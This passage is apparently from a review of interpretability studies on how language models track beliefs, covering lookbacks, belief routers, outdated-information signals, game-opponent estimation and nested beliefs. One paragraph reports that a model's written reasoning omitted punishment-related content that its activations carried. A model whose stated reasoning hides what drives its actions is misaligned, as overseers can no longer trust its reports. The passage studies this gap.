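Prakash and colleagues call each of these retrievals a "lookback". To test the last one, they wrote a second story in which Carla and her cup come first and the cup contains tea. They then copied the last token's activations from this story into the original run. When they copied activations after layer 56, the answer changed from "coffee" to "tea", because those activations already held the word itself. When they copied them between layers 34 and 52, the answer changed to "beer", which is wrong for both stories. Those activations held only the drink's position, first, and the first drink in the original story is beer.

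If the story adds that Carla can observe Bob, she should also know about the beer. The model marks the sentence about visibility, and a further lookback from the question retrieves information about Bob. The stories had only two characters, too few to determine exactly what that information is.

In these stories, a character who didn't see something is ignorant rather than mistaken, and the right answer is "unknown". But Prakash and colleagues also found the mechanism in the collection that includes Noor's story, where characters do hold false beliefs. They found it in Llama 3.1 405B and Qwen2.5 14B too. They analysed only stories the models answered correctly, so the mechanism explains successes better than failures.

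### Keeping belief and reality apart

Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, studied texts such as "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red." Models from three families, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, usually completed "Anna thinks the cup is" with "blue" and "In fact the cup is" with "red". Steele and colleagues found that two separate parts of the activations produce this difference.

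One part, the "value slot", holds a colour. The researchers found it by searching for a small part of the activations that changed the answer about Anna's belief when swapped between texts. Swapping it changed answers about reality almost as effectively (87% to 95%, depending on the model), so the slot doesn't determine whether the model reports a belief or a fact.

The other part, the "router", acts at the end of the question. The researchers copied the router's activations from another text, such as one describing Ben's belief that a lamp is green, into the unfinished sentence "The cup is", which models normally complete with "red". The answer became "blue" and never "green", so the router carried an instruction to answer from the belief, but not a colour. Deleting the belief router from OLMo-2 7B during ordinary runs cut the model's accuracy on belief questions from 96% to 0%. Deleting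 random parts of the same size had almost no effect.

The study also shows why a probe isn't enough. In one model, a probe on the colour word distinguished with perfect accuracy whether the word came from the clause about belief or the clause about reality. A researcher with only this probe might conclude that the model separates belief from reality at that word, but the interventions showed that the choice between them happened at the question.

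Wang, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanist*, report a different division, which their automated research system found in Pythia 1B. Disabling one attention head cut accuracy on what a character believes from 86% to 34%. Disabling three others cut accuracy on the facts from 78% to 21% and raised accuracy on beliefs to 100%. However, the test can't distinguish a head for beliefs from one that copies the stated answer, because the prompt states only the false belief and the model has to know the fact from training. Steele and colleagues' texts always contain both colours, which rules out this shortcut.

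### Out-of-date beliefs, photographs and lists

A model might track people's outdated beliefs with the same components it uses to track any outdated information. Psychologists test for this in people with stories such as one in which a photographer takes a picture of a food truck on Elm Avenue and the truck then moves to Juniper Lane. Readers are asked where the truck is in the photograph. The story has the same structure as a false-belief story, but answering doesn't require tracking anyone's beliefs. In people, a brain region called the right temporoparietal junction responds more to stories about false beliefs than to stories about outdated photographs. Many researchers take this as evidence that the brain has machinery dedicated to thinking about minds, though some dispute this interpretation.

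Sahin and colleagues made this comparison mainly in Qwen2.5 14B, and added a Python programming task. After the command `b = a.copy()`, later changes to the list *a* don't affect *b*, so *b* can go out of date, as a photograph can. After `b = a`, *b* changes whenever *a* does.

They wrote pairs of prompts that isolate whether a belief is out of date. For example, Alice doesn't see a truck move from Elm Avenue to Juniper Lane in one prompt, and watches it move from Juniper Lane to Elm Avenue in the other. She believes it is on Elm Avenue in both, but she is wrong only in the first. Other pairs changed the answer without changing whether the belief was out of date, or changed both. For each of the model's 1,920 attention heads, the researchers copied its output from one prompt into the other and measured how much the answer shifted.

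The heads that responded to divergence, a mismatch between a representation and the current state of the world, were mostly in layers 29 to 35, and the heads that retrieved the answer were mostly in layers 36 to 46. When both things changed, each head's effect was close to the sum of its two separate effects, with a correlation of 0.98. Gemma 2 27B gave similar results.

Mostly the same heads detected divergence in all three tasks. The pattern of effects for beliefs correlated at 0.76 with the pattern for photographs and 0.87 with the pattern for code. The researchers then averaged the divergence signal from each task and added it to 22 of these heads while the model did the other tasks. The table shows how far this shifted the answers, as a percentage of the shift from the task's own signal.

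| Task | Signal from beliefs | Signal from photographs | Signal from code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | 100% | 111% | 75% |
| Photographs | 68% | 100% | 23% |
| Code | 36% | 39% | 100% |

The signal seems to affect the answer by directing attention. When Sahin and colleagues removed the difference between false-belief and true-belief stories from the activations just before most of the retrieval heads, those heads attended more to the truck's current location than to its old one. Adding the difference to the activations for true-belief stories had the opposite effect. They suggest that the divergence signal selects the old or the current value and a lookback then fetches it.

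These results are good evidence that the model solves this kind of story without a dedicated mind-reading mechanism. They don't rule one out elsewhere in the model, and because transfer was uneven, some parts could still be specific to each task. The model could also have theory of mind without a dedicated mechanism, since general mechanisms could support the ability to attribute beliefs and use them to predict actions.

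A more serious limit is that tracking whether a belief is out of date is enough only when there is one belief and two possible answers. If Alice missed the truck's last move and Bob missed the last two, the model would also have to track whose belief is out of date and by how much. Sahin and colleagues didn't test such cases.

### Estimating an opponent during a game

Most of this research uses stories, where the model reports a belief but doesn't have to act on it. *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube, 2026) studied a repeated prisoner's dilemma with the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. The player was a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model, a version of Qwen trained on output from DeepSeek-R1. The prompt showed up to ten past rounds and gave a 70% chance of another round. The opponents followed five fixed strategies, including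 "grim", which cooperates until the model defects once and then always defects.

After each sentence of the model's reasoning, the researchers cut the text off and added a multiple-choice question about the opponent's strategy. They recorded the probability the model gave each option, and did the same for the model's next move. The table shows the average probabilities before and after the reasoning, over 50 games per opponent.

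| Opponent | Identified correctly, before → after | Probability of the best move, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 2% → 88% | 27% → 83% |
| Always defects | 91% → 96% | 34% → 94% |
| Random | 0% → 26% | 32% → 87% |
| Grim | 10% → 21% | 41% → 88% |
| Tit-for-tat | 49% → 51% | 71% → 35% |

The estimate of the opponent usually settled before the move did. Against a player who always cooperated, it typically settled 40% of the way through the reasoning, while across all opponents the move settled at about 98%. Changes in the estimate also predicted later changes in the move better than the reverse, though for some opponents the difference was small.

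Against tit-for-tat, reasoning made the model's play worse. In 95% of the rounds where its final estimate was wrong, it had identified tit-for-tat earlier in its reasoning and then abandoned it. Abandoning it wasn't always a mistake, because after ten rounds of mutual defection, tit-for-tat looks the same as a player who always defects. But cooperating once would tell them apart. If each round has a 70% chance of being followed by another, continuing to defect earns 1/0.3 = 3.3 points on average. Cooperating earns 7 if the opponent plays tit-for-tat and the model keeps cooperating, and 2.3 if the opponent always defects and the model goes back to defecting. Cooperating therefore has the higher expected score if the probability of tit-for-tat is above about 21%.

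It is uncertain whether the estimate drives the move. The model played well against random and grim opponents without identifying them, since defecting is a good choice when it is unsure about a random player or has already provoked a grim one. Rereading the history might also change the estimate and the move independently. Tirapongprasert and colleagues showed that deleting a sentence from the text can change the model's later predictions, but they didn't alter the estimate in the activations and check whether the move changed too. The multiple-choice question might also have prompted an estimate that the model wouldn't otherwise have formed.

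The written reasoning also leaves things out. Tirapongprasert and colleagues used a method that identifies which words a model's activations make it more likely to write later. In 71% of rounds, the method found words about punishment that never appeared in the reasoning.

*CoSToM* (Li, Shi and Deng, 2026) illustrates the gap between literal and functional theory of mind with a negotiation in which a model correctly infers that its partner wants firewood, then offers water. The researchers copied activations from a model reading such dialogues into a second copy of the model, which then answered questions about the speakers' beliefs, desires and intentions. The answers were generally most accurate with activations from the earliest layers. This doesn't necessarily mean that models infer mental states in those layers, because early activations still closely reflect the text, and the second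 copy could have made the inferences itself. When the researchers trained the early layers to make these answers more accurate, the negotiations improved.

### Beliefs about beliefs

Few of these experiments go beyond what one character believes about the world. In an appendix, Steele and colleagues report that one model used the same value slot for nested beliefs, such as "Anna thinks Ben thinks the cup is blue", while a different 14-billion-parameter model had a separate router for them.

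Even the behavioural evidence is weaker than it looks. Suppose Amy, Ben, Carol and Dan all watch someone move a cake. The question "Where does Amy think Ben thinks Carol thinks Dan thinks the cake is?" is about a fourth-order belief, but knowing the cake's location is enough to answer it. *Beyond Belief Nesting* (You, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that only 2.5% of the fourth-order questions in a well-known test depended on four separate events. The paper's own stories make each further step in the chain depend on a different event. On these stories, without extended reasoning, GPT-6 Sol's accuracy fell from 92% on first-order questions to 32.5% on fourth-order ones, and the average of four leading models fell from 73.5% to 20%. People who couldn't reread the stories got 6.7% of the fourth-order questions right. With reasoning switched on, the models averaged 60.5%.

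You et al. then looked inside Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3 32B. Of the models' fourth-order errors, 75% of Gemma's and 50% of Qwen's would have been correct answers for a shorter chain of beliefs, such as where Amy thinks Ben thinks the cake is. Hiding single paragraphs from the models' attention showed that these errors depended mostly on the paragraph that supported the shorter chain, so the models were using evidence for the wrong belief.

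The four leading models were more accurate when they only recorded who saw each event and who knew about it, and an ordinary program then worked through the chain of beliefs. They averaged 70% accuracy at fourth order and 81% at fifth, compared with 39% and 35% when they reasoned step by step in writing.
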